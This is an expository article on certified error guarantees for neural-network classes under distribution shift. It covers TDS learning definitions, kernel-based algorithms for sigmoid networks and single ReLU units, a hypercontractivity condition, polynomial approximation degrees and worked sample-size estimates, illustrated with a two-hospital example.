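# Certified guarantees under distribution shift for neural network classes

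## What a certificate under distribution shift promises

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose hospital A has records of past patients and their treatment outcomes, and trains a model to predict the outcome from the record. Hospital B wants to use the model, but it has only its own patients' records, without outcomes. Stavropoulos uses this example to introduce the problem in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites studies in which models for detecting skin cancer, pneumonia and other diseases generalised badly, often because of distribution shift.

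Without outcomes, B cannot measure the model's error and can only compare its records with A's. For which classes of neural network are that comparison and A's labelled data enough to prove that the error at B is low, and can a computer produce the proof in reasonable time?

### The definition

The positive results for networks rest on a definition by Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. It belongs to a framework called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, and it covers regression, where the label is a number. The training distribution D is the source of the labelled examples, here A's records with their outcomes. The test distribution D′ is the source of the cases met in use, and the learner sees only unlabelled inputs from it, here B's records. The error of a predictor h on D is the square root of its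 mean squared error,

err(h; D) = √E[(y − h(x))²],

where x is an input and y its label, so the error comes in the units of the label. Now fix a class F of functions, for example all networks up to a certain size. Two numbers describe how well the class can do:

opt = the minimum of err(f; D) over all f in F

λ = the minimum of err(f; D) + err(f; D′) over all f in F

Thus opt is the lowest training error in the class, and λ, the joint error, is the smallest sum of training and test error that a single function achieves. For given ε and δ between 0 and 1, the learner either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor h, with two properties:

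- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then err(h; D′) ≤ opt + λ + ε.
- **Completeness.** If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses δ, the tolerated chance of an unlucky sample, and ε, the excess error. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computing time.

The class F serves only as the benchmark, so the predictor h need not belong to it. In the algorithms of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, h is a polynomial or a closely related function, clipped to the range of the labels. The certificate therefore applies to h, not to a network that hospital A has already trained.

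Suppose the outcome is a score between 0 and 1, opt = 0.10, and the best joint function f\* has error 0.12 at A and 0.15 at B. Then λ = 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27, and an accepted predictor h has error at most 0.37 + ε at B. The bound comes from the triangle inequality. On A's patients, h lies within about 0.10 of the outcomes and f\* within 0.12, so the two lie within about 0.22 of each other. If a test on the records shows that this distance does not grow at B, then h also lies within about 0.22 of f\* there. Since f\* lies within 0.15 of B's outcomes, h lies within about 0.37 of them. The certificate therefore allows more than twice the error of f\*, which is in the class.

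Some of this slack remains even without shift. If B's records and outcomes follow the same distribution as A's, the best joint function is the best function at A, with its error counted twice. So λ = 2·opt, and the bound is 3·opt + ε, or 0.30 + ε in the example. The goal in agnostic learning, the standard theory for arbitrary labels without shift, is opt + ε. Here h does about that well, because it fits A's data almost as closely as the best function in the class, but the learner has no way to know that the two distributions match.

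*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) pointed out the factor of three for classifiers and removed one of the three terms. The new requirement is that, for every f in the class, h disagrees with f on the test inputs at a rate no higher than f's error rate on the training data plus ε. Any such h has test error at most λ + ε. The definition for regression still includes the extra opt term.

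### Why λ stays in the bound

The joint error λ is awkward to have in a guarantee because it contains err(f; D′), which can't be computed without hospital B's outcomes. Hospital A can estimate opt from its own data, but nobody can estimate λ from the data the learner receives. The guarantee is therefore an inequality with one unknown, and it gives a numerical bound only when someone has grounds to believe that a single network could predict well at both hospitals. In the realizable case, where one function in F produces the labels at both hospitals exactly, opt and λ are zero and the bound is ε.

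If B collects some outcomes, it can use them to estimate λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reports an analysis showing how to do this consistently from some labelled test data. With enough such labels, though, B could also check the predictor directly.

Klivans and colleagues proved that an error guarantee for classifiers must include λ. Suppose some function f in the class produces A's labels, and B's inputs have the same distribution as A's. In one case, f also produces B's labels. In another, B's labels are all flipped, as if B recorded "1" for a relapse where A recorded "1" for a recovery. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and completeness requires it to accept. In the first case λ = 0, so its predictor must be nearly perfect. The same predictor is then nearly always wrong in the second case, where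 λ = 1, so a guarantee clearly below λ would be false.

The argument carries over to regression. Let the second world have labels −f(x), assume that F contains f, and write ‖f‖ for the root mean square of f over the inputs. In the first world h must lie within ε of f, so its error in the second is at least 2‖f‖ − ε, where 2‖f‖ equals λ. Klivans and colleagues call their construction contrived, since no sensible notion of learning could succeed when the training labels carry so little information about the test labels. That seems right, but the construction also shows that comparing the inputs in patient records can reveal a change in the patients but never a change in how the same patients fare.

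### Free test inputs and the right to refuse

The definition puts no condition on the test inputs, because any such condition would assume something about B's patients, and that is what is in doubt. The learner tests their records instead. The training inputs, however, must be bounded or at least have thin tails. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that efficient TDS learning needs some assumption on the training inputs even for simple classes. They did so through an equivalence with PQ learning, in which the predictor may abstain on single inputs. The test labels also need some bound on their size, which a score between 0 and 1 satisfies.

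The guarantee can leave the test distribution free only because the learner may refuse to answer. B's patients might all be of a kind that A has never treated, and A's data could then give no information about the right predictions. A learner that always had to answer would be wrong on some such test distribution. Completeness rules out a learner that avoids errors by always refusing.

Completeness applies only when the two input distributions are equal. If B's patients are slightly older on average, the learner may refuse even if its predictor would have worked well. A refusal is evidence of a shift in the inputs but not of a high error.

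Some learners for classifiers have a stronger form of completeness. Stavropoulos describes "universal" learners, which accept every test distribution that is suitably spread out and free of heavy tails, and "tolerant" learners, which accept whenever the training and test input distributions are close. Tolerance loosens the error bound. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the tolerant learner accepts every test distribution within a distance θ of the training distribution in total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event). Its bound multiplies opt and the training part of λ by a factor c > 1 and adds cθ/(c − 1). A c closer to 1 makes the first two terms smaller but the last one larger.

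### Where the framework came from

The bound opt + λ + ε comes from domain adaptation theory, which dates to the mid-2000s. The standard result for classifiers, in the form Stavropoulos (2026) gives, bounds the test error of h by the sum of its training error, λ and a discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest increase, over all f in the class, in the disagreement between h and f from the training inputs to the test inputs. It involves no labels, and a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate it, but the computation is hard because the definition covers every function in the class. Stavropoulos notes that deciding whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. Measuring a general statistical distance between the training and test inputs instead can take a number of samples exponential in the number of features.

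Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan designed TDS learning to avoid both computations. Their learner runs a test that needs less computation. Passing the test is sufficient for the guarantee, and the test passes when there is no shift. The first results covered only classifiers: halfspaces (which answer yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small Boolean formulas. The training inputs had to follow a Gaussian distribution, a uniform distribution on the corners of a cube, or a similarly regular distribution. Two 2024 papers extended the list. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) improved the algorithms for intersections, and *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave efficient tests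 for a localized discrepancy, computed only around the classifier that the learner outputs.

Efficient regression algorithms existed for linear functions, but not for networks until the 2025 paper. Extending them to networks was harder in one respect because squared loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs can distort an average. But a network's output changes gradually with its input, while a classifier's output jumps at its boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could therefore drop the assumption, needed for earlier TDS results, that training inputs do not concentrate in thin regions such as the area around a boundary.

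### Networks, polynomials and the price of a degree

A network of depth t has t weight matrices V₁, …, Vₜ and an activation function σ, which acts on each coordinate separately. It computes

f₁(x) = V₁x, and then fᵢ(x) = Vᵢ σ(fᵢ₋₁(x)) for i = 2, …, t,

and its output is the single number fₜ(x). Depth t = 2 thus means one hidden layer. The input has d coordinates and the first hidden layer has k units. The weight bound W limits the sum of the absolute values of all weights after the first layer, and L is the Lipschitz constant of σ, its steepest slope. Two activation functions recur: the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU max(0, x), which has a kink at zero.

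These parameters limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that if every row of V₁ has length at most 1, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most √k·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹ times that distance. With k = 4, W = 2 and L = 1, the factor is 4 for one hidden layer and 8 for two. All the cases depend on approximating the function with a polynomial, which is harder when the function can change faster.

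A polynomial q is an (ε, R)-uniform approximation of a function g if |q(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of the ball of radius R around the origin. For example, the polynomial x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 is within 1/16 of the ReLU everywhere on the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 3, outside the interval, it gives about 6.06, while the ReLU gives 3. The error of a polynomial approximation typically grows quickly outside the region of approximation, so the radius R matters, and unbounded inputs need separate treatment.

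The notion is useful under shift because it requires the approximation to hold at every point. An approximation that was good only on average over A's patients could fail at B, where a type of patient that is rare at A may be common. An approximation that holds throughout the ball holds for any distribution inside it, including the one nobody has described.

Polynomials also make the two hospitals comparable. Take two straight lines in a single variable, and let a + bx be their difference. The mean of its square is

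a² + 2ab·E[x] + b²·E[x²],

so it depends on the data only through the averages of x and x². In general, the squared difference of two polynomials of degree ℓ is a polynomial of degree 2ℓ, and its mean depends only on the averages of products of up to 2ℓ coordinates, the moments of the inputs. If these averages agree closely enough at A and at B, then any two polynomials of degree ℓ with bounded coefficients are about as far apart at B as they are at A. Klivans and colleagues call this the transfer lemma.

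It supplies the step assumed in the example with 0.37. The learner fits a polynomial h to A's outcomes. Another polynomial approximates the unknown network f\* to within ε throughout the ball. On A's patients, h and this polynomial differ by about 0.22, and if the check on the records succeeds, they differ by about the same amount at B. The learner doesn't need to find f\*, which would require B's outcomes, because the check covers all polynomials of the given degree at once.

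The learner's running time depends on the degree ℓ. With d = 100 features there are 5,151 products of degree at most 2, and about 47 trillion of degree at most 10. For unbounded inputs the learner compares moments one by one, and its running time is d raised to a power that grows with ℓ. For bounded inputs it can avoid writing the products out by using a kernel, a formula for inner products of long feature vectors, which leaves a factor roughly exponential in ℓ. Whether learning a class is practical then depends on how fast ℓ must grow as ε shrinks. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, ℓ grows like log(1/ε), so this factor is only polynomial in 1/ε. For a single ReLU, the construction needs ℓ to grow like 1/ε because of the kink, and the running time contains a factor of 2 to the power O(1/ε).

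## One hidden layer of sigmoid units on bounded data

A network with one hidden layer of k sigmoid units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x),

where σ is the sigmoid, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j and aⱼ is its output weight. Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtained their strongest result for this class: a TDS learner whose running time and sample size are polynomial in the number of features d, in 1/ε, in the weight bound W and in the label bound M. All labels lie between −M and M, and W bounds |a₁| + … + |aₖ|. The number of units k does not appear, so the hidden layer can be as wide as one likes if its output weights stay small in total.

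Hospital A's training inputs must lie in a ball of constant radius R, and the length of every wⱼ must be bounded by a constant. The training distribution must also be hypercontractive, which roughly means that rare inputs do not dominate the average size of a polynomial. The theorem fixes the failure probability δ at 0.1 and places no restrictions on Hospital B's inputs.

The learning half of the method comes from Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2017), whose *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* gave the first algorithms for these networks that are polynomial in all parameters when training and test data come from the same distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept their way of fitting the data and used the same tools to build a test for distribution shift.

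### Sigmoids as polynomials

The sigmoid has no kink, and low-degree polynomials approximate it closely. Between −1 and 1, the line 1/2 + u/4 stays within 0.019 of σ(u), and the cubic 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 stays within 0.002. A 2014 theorem of Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir shows that a degree of order R·log(R/ε) is enough for error ε on the interval from −R to R. To keep the whole network's error within ε, each unit's error must be within ε/W, because the output weights multiply these errors and sum to at most W. If R and the lengths of the wⱼ are held constant, the degree ℓ is therefore of order log(W/ε), and the kernel method's factor that is exponential in ℓ becomes a constant power of W/ε.

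If the inputs lie in the unit ball and each wⱼ has length at most 1, the input to every hidden unit is between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid is almost straight. A network with W = 5 is then within 5 × 0.019 = 0.095 of a linear function. The units can be less linear only if the weight vectors are longer or the inputs come from a larger ball. Apart from logarithms, the bound on ℓ grows in proportion to the product of the maximum weight length and the ball's radius. The running time is polynomial for any fixed limit on this product, but the power of W/ε grows with the limit because ℓ appears in an exponent.

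### Fitting a polynomial without writing it out

A polynomial of degree ℓ is a linear function of products of coordinates, so fitting one is linear regression with the products as features. With d = 100 coordinates, there are about 4.3 trillion products of degree at most 9, so the learner uses a kernel instead of listing them.

Take two coordinates and degree 2, and let the feature list be

ψ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²).

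Multiplying the lists of two inputs x and z entry by entry and adding up gives 1 + x·z + (x·z)². In general, the multinomial kernel of degree ℓ is

K(x, z) = 1 + (x·z) + (x·z)² + … + (x·z)^ℓ.

Evaluating the kernel at d = 100 and ℓ = 9 takes one inner product of 100 numbers and a few powers. The computer never writes out the list ψ, so including both x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ wastes no computation. Goel and colleagues chose this form because the shorter list usually used for a polynomial kernel has very large coefficients.

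Every polynomial of degree ℓ has the form p(x) = v·ψ(x) for some vector v. The learner limits the squared length v·v to at most B, because without a limit it could fit any peculiarity of the sample.

The networks of interest fall within the limit. If a polynomial p in one variable has coefficients β₀, …, β_ℓ and w has length at most 1, then p(w·x) has a vector of squared length at most β₀² + … + β_ℓ². For the cubic above, this sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0004, or about 0.313. Combining the units with output weights that sum to W multiplies the length by at most W, so a squared length of 0.313·W² is enough for the network. This bound does not depend on d, the number of input features. The size of the feature list does not matter either, because the gap between sample averages and true averages, for all functions within the limit at once, depends on √(AB/m), where m is the number of examples and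 A is the largest value of K(x, x) in the ball. In the unit ball, A = ℓ + 1.

The vector v still has trillions of entries. The representer theorem removes this last obstacle. Given examples x₁, …, xₘ, split v into a part that is a combination of ψ(x₁), …, ψ(xₘ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the prediction v·ψ(xᵢ) on any example, but it makes v longer. Dropping it leaves the fit unchanged and respects the limit. Some best-fitting polynomial therefore has the form

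p(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₘK(xₘ, x),

and the computer only has to find the m numbers α₁, …, αₘ. This is a least-squares problem with one convex constraint, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in m.

Goel and colleagues credit the approach to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who learned halfspaces with the kernel 1/(1 − x·z/2). For polynomials of degree ℓ, the multinomial kernel improves the bound on the squared length by a factor of 2^ℓ.

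### The algorithm

The learner of Chandrasekaran and colleagues takes A, B, M, R, ε and δ as given, along with a constant C that describes the training distribution. It proceeds as follows.

1. **Reference samples.** Draw m labelled examples from hospital A and m unlabelled inputs from hospital B. Call the two sets of inputs S and S′. If any input in S′ lies outside the ball of radius R, reject.
2. **Fit.** Find the combination p̂ of the kernel functions K(z, ·), with z in S, that has the lowest squared error on A's outcomes and a squared length of at most B.
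3. **Features.** Describe any input x by the list φ(x) of its 2m kernel values K(x, z), with z running through both S and S′.
4. **Verification samples.** Draw N new unlabelled inputs from each hospital, V from A and V′ from B. If any input in V′ lies outside the ball, reject.
5. **Matrices.** For every pair z, w of reference inputs, average K(x, z)·K(x, w) over V. These averages form a matrix Φ with 2m rows and columns. Do the same over V′ to get Φ′.
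6. **Ratio.** Find the largest value ρ of aᵀΦ′a / aᵀΦa over all vectors a.
7. **Decision.** If ρ exceeds 1 + ε²/(50AB), reject. Otherwise accept and output h, which is p̂ with its values clipped to the range from −M to M.

A vector a defines a function g(x) = a·φ(x), and aᵀΦa is the mean of g² over V. So ρ is the largest factor by which the mean square of any such function grows from A's inputs to B's. The difference between p̂ and another combination of the features is also such a function, so if ρ is close to 1, two combinations that nearly agree on A's inputs also nearly agree on B's. The transfer lemma gives the same conclusion by comparing moments, but the kernel version does this without listing them.

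The maximum in step 6 is over infinitely many vectors, but the learner can compute it by solving an ordinary eigenvalue problem. It first checks whether some combination is zero on all of V but not on all of V′. If so, the ratio is infinite and the learner rejects. Otherwise, it multiplies Φ′ on both sides by the inverse square root of Φ and finds the largest eigenvalue of the result.

Some inputs at B may lie outside the ball but be too rare to appear in the samples. A polynomial can take very large values on these inputs, but clipping limits the error of every prediction to at most 2M.

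### Why the test needs four samples and a ratio

The fit uses only A's reference inputs, but the features also use B's because features built from A's alone can miss a difference between the hospitals. Suppose x₂ is the dose of a drug that nobody at A takes, so x₂ = 0 for every patient there. With ℓ = 1, the kernel is 1 + x·z, which equals 1 + x₁z₁ when z is a patient from A. Features built only from A's patients would therefore ignore the dose. The test would compare the hospitals on functions of x₁, find no difference, and accept. But the outcomes at B might depend heavily on the dose, and a function that predicts well at both hospitals would then have to include it. If the features also use B's patients, some combination of them equals x₂. Its mean square is zero at A and positive at B, so the ratio is infinite and the learner rejects.

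The proof uses the representer theorem to replace the best joint function f\*, which attains λ, with a combination of kernel functions. The theorem guarantees agreement with f\* only at the inputs that supply the kernel functions. Those inputs must include B's reference inputs, because otherwise the combination could differ from f\* at B.

The verification samples must be fresh because the features depend on the reference samples. If the learner reused S and S′ to compute the matrices, it would have 2m features but only m inputs from each hospital, so some non-zero vector a would give a function that vanishes at all m of A's inputs. If the feature space has more than m dimensions and the inputs are in general position, some such function is non-zero at one or more of B's inputs. The ratio would then be infinite, and the learner would reject even if the two hospitals had identical distributions.

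The comparison must be a ratio because the learner has no limit on the size of the coefficients a. Suppose

Φ = diag(1, 0.01) and Φ′ = diag(1, 0.04).

The entries differ by at most 0.03, so a test that allowed a difference of 0.05 would pass. But a function along the second direction with coefficient 10 has mean square 100 × 0.01 = 1 at A and 100 × 0.04 = 4 at B. Squared errors in that direction quadruple whatever the coefficient, so the learner rejects.

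The bound B limits the length of the vector v, which can be short even when the coefficients are large. For example, two patients with almost the same record have almost the same kernel function, so their terms nearly cancel if one has a coefficient of 1,000 and the other −1,000.

### Why an accepted predictor has low error

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general theorem that applies to any class and any kernel under these conditions:

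- For every function in the class, some polynomial (more generally, some function v·ψ(x) for the kernel in use) with squared length at most B stays within ε of it throughout the ball of radius R.
- The training inputs lie in that ball, and their distribution is hypercontractive with constant C.
- The labels at both hospitals lie between −M and M.

The algorithm is then a TDS learner with excess error 5ε and failure probability δ. Its running time is the time for one kernel evaluation times a polynomial in d, 1/ε, A, B, M, C^ℓ, 2^ℓ and (log(1/δ))^ℓ. The same theorem covers deeper networks, with a kernel composed of several multinomial kernels, and a single ReLU, with a higher degree.

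The proof of soundness is a longer version of the triangle argument behind the example with 0.37. Let q be the stand-in for f\*, the combination of the 2m features that the representer theorem supplies. The learner never computes q, and the proof only requires that q exists. All distances below are root mean squares over the sample or distribution named. The proof bounds the distance from h to B's outcomes by going through A's data, and each step adds a term to the bound.

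| Step | Reason | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| From B's outcomes to f\* | triangle inequality | err(f\*; D′) |
| Distance from h to f\*: from all of B to the sample S′ | h does not depend on S′, so the sample average is reliable | 0.1ε |
| Replace f\* by q on S′ | q agrees with a good polynomial approximation at the reference inputs | 1.5ε |
| From S′ to the new sample V′ | averages are reliable for all functions of bounded length at once | 0.2ε |
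| From V′ at B to V at A | the ratio test passed | 0.3ε |
| From V to the reference sample S | averages are reliable for all functions of bounded length at once | 0.2ε |
| Replace q by f\* on S | as on S′ | 1.5ε |
| Error of f\* on A's labelled sample | sample average | err(f\*; D) + 0.1ε |
| Error of p̂ on A's labelled sample | p̂ fits at least as well as a polynomial close to the best function at A | opt + 1.1ε |

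The errors of f\* at the two hospitals add up to λ, and the ε terms add up to 5ε, so the total is opt + λ + 5ε.

The move from S′ to V′ requires a bound that holds for every candidate q at once, because q was chosen using S′ and could fit that sample unusually well. The limit on the squared length provides this bound. A fixed function would need only the elementary bound for averages that the proof uses for h.

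The proof uses the ratio test in one step. The test allows the ratio to exceed 1 by at most τ = ε²/(50AB). If the test passes, the distance between p̂ and q grows by a factor of at most √(1 + τ) from V to V′. Both functions are at most √(AB) in size throughout the ball, so their distance at A is at most 2√(AB). The proof bounds the growth by √τ·2√(AB), or about 0.28ε.

This chain does not use hypercontractivity, so if A's data violate that condition, an accepted predictor still has the promised error as long as the other conditions hold. The learner may, however, reject when it should not. For a hospital that can't verify hypercontractivity for its own patient distribution, an unnecessary rejection is better than an invalid certificate.

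### Why the test passes when nothing has changed

When the two input distributions are equal, the matrices Φ and Φ′ estimate the same quantity from two samples, so only sampling error can violate completeness. Because the test uses the largest ratio over all combinations of features, one badly estimated combination is enough to cause a wrongful rejection.

Rare features are the typical cause. Suppose x₁ is 1 for the one patient in a million who has some rare condition, and 0 for everyone else. In samples of a million from each hospital, A's might contain one such patient and B's two. The mean square of x₁ is then twice as large in B's sample, and the learner rejects even though the hospitals don't differ. If A's sample contains none and B's contains one, the ratio is infinite.

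Hypercontractivity limits how extreme such cases can be. A distribution is hypercontractive with constant C if, for every polynomial p of degree ℓ and every positive whole number t,

E[p(x)²ᵗ] ≤ (Ct)^(2ℓt) · (E[p(x)²])ᵗ.

Rare large values dominate the high moment on the left side, while the right side depends on the mean square. For the rare condition, the means of x₁² and x₁⁴ are both 10⁻⁶. With t = 2 and ℓ = 1, the inequality becomes 10⁻⁶ ≤ (2C)⁴ · 10⁻¹², so C must be at least about 16, and a rarer condition would require a larger C.

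Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that many common distributions satisfy the inequality with a constant C, including the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube and all log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body. These examples are smooth or balanced, but medical records contain many yes-or-no entries that are almost always "no", and for such data C could be large, though still finite.

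A concentration lemma turns the condition into a sample size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted it from a 2024 paper by Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan. For n features that do not depend on the sample, suppose the sample has at least

(64·C·n²/η²) · (4C·log₂(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1)

inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated mean square of every combination of features lies within a factor 1 ± η of its true value. The proof applies the lemma to V and to V′ with η = τ/4. The largest ratio is then at most (1 + τ/4)/(1 − τ/4), which is below 1 + τ, and the learner accepts.

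Goel and colleagues did not need hypercontractivity. Their algorithm works for any distribution on the unit ball, because a learner that never tests for shift can't reject by mistake. The condition is therefore needed for the test rather than for learning. Whether another test could avoid it is a question about lower bounds, discussed in a later section.

### How large the polynomial is

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that, on bounded data, their running times match the best known ones for learning without shift. For this class, the match means that both are polynomial. The sample sizes in the algorithm are

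m = c·(ABM)⁴/ε⁴ · log(1/δ) and N = c·m²·ABC/ε⁴ · (4C·log(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1),

where c is a large constant. Take A = B = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, which are modest values. In the unit ball, A = 10 corresponds to degree 9, and for incoming weight vectors of length at most 1, B = 10 allows output weights that sum to about 5.6. Set c, C and the factors containing δ to one for the moment. Then

- the reference sample from each hospital has m = 100⁴/0.1⁴ = 10¹² inputs,
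- the verification sample from each hospital has N = 10²⁴ × 100 × 10⁴ = 10³⁰ inputs,
- the learner rejects if the ratio exceeds 1 + 0.01/5,000 = 1.000002.

No hospital has a trillion patients. The two matrices would have 4 × 10²⁴ entries each, and each prediction would require summing a trillion kernel values.

At this size, the kernel saves little when d = 100, since φ has 2 trillion features, about half as many as the 4.3 trillion products of degree at most 9. The saving grows with d because m does not depend on d. With 1,000 input features, there are about 3 × 10²¹ products, but φ still has 2 trillion entries.

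The factor set to one in N is also large. With C = 1, δ = 0.1 and logarithms to base 2, as in the lemma, its base 4C·log₂(4/δ) is about 21.3. At degree ℓ = 9, the exponent 4ℓ + 1 is 37, so the factor is about 10⁴⁹. Each further degree multiplies it by about 205,000. Since ℓ grows like log(1/ε), the bound is still polynomial in 1/ε, but with a very high power. That power also rises as δ shrinks, which is why the polynomial bound is stated for a fixed δ.

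The formula for N also seems to contain a slip. The lemma's sample size grows with 1/η², and the proof sets η to τ/4, which is ε²/(200AB). So 1/η² is proportional to (AB)²/ε⁴, but the formula has AB/ε⁴. The constant c cannot absorb the missing factor of AB, which varies with the class and with ε. The conference version by Chandrasekaran and colleagues has the same formula. Correcting it raises the verification sample in the example from 10³⁰ to 10³², but the theorem still holds because the running time remains polynomial.

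A different threshold would make the printed formula correct. The proof in effect bounds √(1 + τ) by 1 + √τ, but for small τ the bound 1 + τ/2 is much tighter. With the tighter bound, the distance between p̂ and q grows by at most τ·√(AB) from A to B. To keep this growth within 0.3ε, τ can be as large as 0.3ε/√(AB), which is 0.003 in the example instead of 0.000002. The lemma then requires a sample size proportional to AB/ε², and the printed N is more than enough.

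The change affects how often the learner would accept. Consider a single input feature, age, and polynomials of degree 1. If A's and B's patients have the same spread of ages but their mean ages differ by u standard deviations, the largest ratio is about 1 + u for small u. With a standard deviation of 20 years, a threshold of 1.000002 corresponds to a difference in mean age of about 21 minutes, and a threshold of 1.003 to about 22 days. Even with the looser threshold, the learner would refuse almost any real pair of hospitals, given samples large enough to run the test.

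An acceptance at ε = 0.1 would also guarantee little, because the excess error in the theorem is 5ε, or 0.5. If the outcome is a score between 0 and 1, a predictor that always answers 0.5 has error at most 0.5 at any hospital, without any data or testing. For an excess error of 0.1, the learner must run with ε = 0.02. With A and B still at 10 and the other factors at one, the printed formulas then give a reference sample of about 6 × 10¹⁴ inputs, a verification sample of about 2 × 10³⁸ and a threshold of 1.00000008.

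## A single ReLU unit: what accuracy costs

A single ReLU unit computes f(x) = max(0, w·x). It suits an outcome that stays at zero until some weighted sum of a patient's features becomes positive, and then rises in proportion to it. The learner has only one weight vector to account for, whereas a hidden layer of sigmoids can have any number. Yet a certificate for the single ReLU costs far more. For weight vectors of length 1, Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a TDS learner with running time and sample size

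poly(d, M) · 2^(O(1/ε)).

The conditions and the algorithm are the same as in the sigmoid case. The exponential dependence on 1/ε comes from the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate the ReLU.

### The degree a kink requires

The ReLU is a straight line plus half an absolute value:

max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2.

The ReLU can be written as u/2 + |u|/2. A polynomial of degree 1 or higher can reproduce u/2 exactly, so the best error for the ReLU at any such degree is half the best error for |u|.

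The smallest possible error is 1/16 for both degree 2 and degree 3. The quadratic given earlier, u²/2 + u/2 + 1/16, achieves it, differing from the ReLU by exactly 1/16 at the five points −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, alternately above and below. If a polynomial of degree at most 3 came closer everywhere on the interval, its difference from the quadratic would change sign between each pair of neighbouring points. The difference would then have at least four zeros, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3 has at most three.

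For high degrees the answer is a classical theorem. In 1914 Sergei Bernstein proved that the best error for |u| on the interval from −1 to 1, multiplied by the degree, tends to a constant. *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]* gives its value as 0.28016. The best error for a ReLU at degree ℓ is therefore about 0.14/ℓ. The estimate is already close at degree 2, where it gives 0.07 and the true value is 0.0625. To get within ε, the polynomial needs degree

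ℓ ≈ 0.14/ε,

which is 14 for ε = 0.01 and about 140 for ε = 0.001. Halving the error doubles the degree.

For a sigmoid on the same interval, each further odd power cuts the error about fortyfold. The best line is within 0.005, the best cubic within about 0.0001 and the best polynomial of degree 5 within 0.000003. (The line and cubic given earlier for the sigmoid are slightly worse, because their coefficients match the sigmoid at zero instead of spreading the error over the interval.)

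| Largest error allowed | Degree for one sigmoid | Degree for one ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 3 | about 140 |
| 0.000001 | 7 | about 140,000 |

Adding more sigmoids hardly changes this, because only the sum of their absolute output weights matters. If that sum is 5, approximating each sigmoid to within 0.0002 keeps the total error within 0.001, and a cubic still suffices.

The difference arises because a polynomial of limited degree cannot turn sharply. Near the middle of the interval, a polynomial of degree ℓ with values of moderate size needs a stretch of length about 1/ℓ to change direction. The ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1 at a single point, so the polynomial has to round that corner, which causes an error proportional to 1/ℓ. A sigmoid whose input stays between −1 and 1 avoids this error because it has no corner.

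Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't use Bernstein's constant. They take the degree from Jackson's theorem, which holds for every function of limited steepness. In one variable, with the best constant known for it, a function with slope at most L has a polynomial of degree ℓ within

(π/2) · LR/(ℓ + 1)

throughout the interval from −R to R. For L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01 this guarantees a degree of about 156, eleven times what the ReLU needs. The order, 1/ε, is the same. The ReLU is thus about as hard to approximate as any function of its steepness, up to a constant factor, and the general theorem gives away little by ignoring its particular shape.

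The running time above holds, with L in the exponent, for one unit with any Lipschitz activation. The learner doesn't need to know the activation, because it only fits a polynomial to A's outcomes. Statisticians call such a function, an unknown curve applied to an unknown weighted sum, a single-index model.

For a fixed error, the degree grows in proportion to the radius of the ball. Since max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for positive c, an error of ε on a ball of radius R amounts to an error of ε/R on the unit ball, so the degree is about 0.14·R/ε. According to *Extremal Polynomials and Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (2018), Bernstein made essential use of this scaling property in a 1938 paper to relate the interval from −1 to 1 to the interval from −n to n. For the sigmoid, the degree is of order R·log(R/ε), so it grows with radius at about the same rate as for the ReLU, and the two differ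 only in how the degree depends on accuracy.

### From the degree to the running time

The kernel keeps the running time polynomial in d, even at degree 140. But the running time has factors exponential in ℓ. It also grows with B, the bound on the squared length of the polynomial's coefficient vector, and B is itself exponential in ℓ.

A polynomial with modest values can have very large coefficients, because its terms cancel. One standard approximation, the Chebyshev series of the ReLU cut off at degree 14, stays within 0.022 of the ReLU on the unit interval. Its u¹⁰ coefficient is about 159, its u⁸ and u¹² coefficients are below −100, and the squares of all its coefficients add up to about 57,000. For the sigmoid's cubic, that sum was 0.313. The reference sample size grows with the fourth power of B, so a B of 57,000 alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁹.

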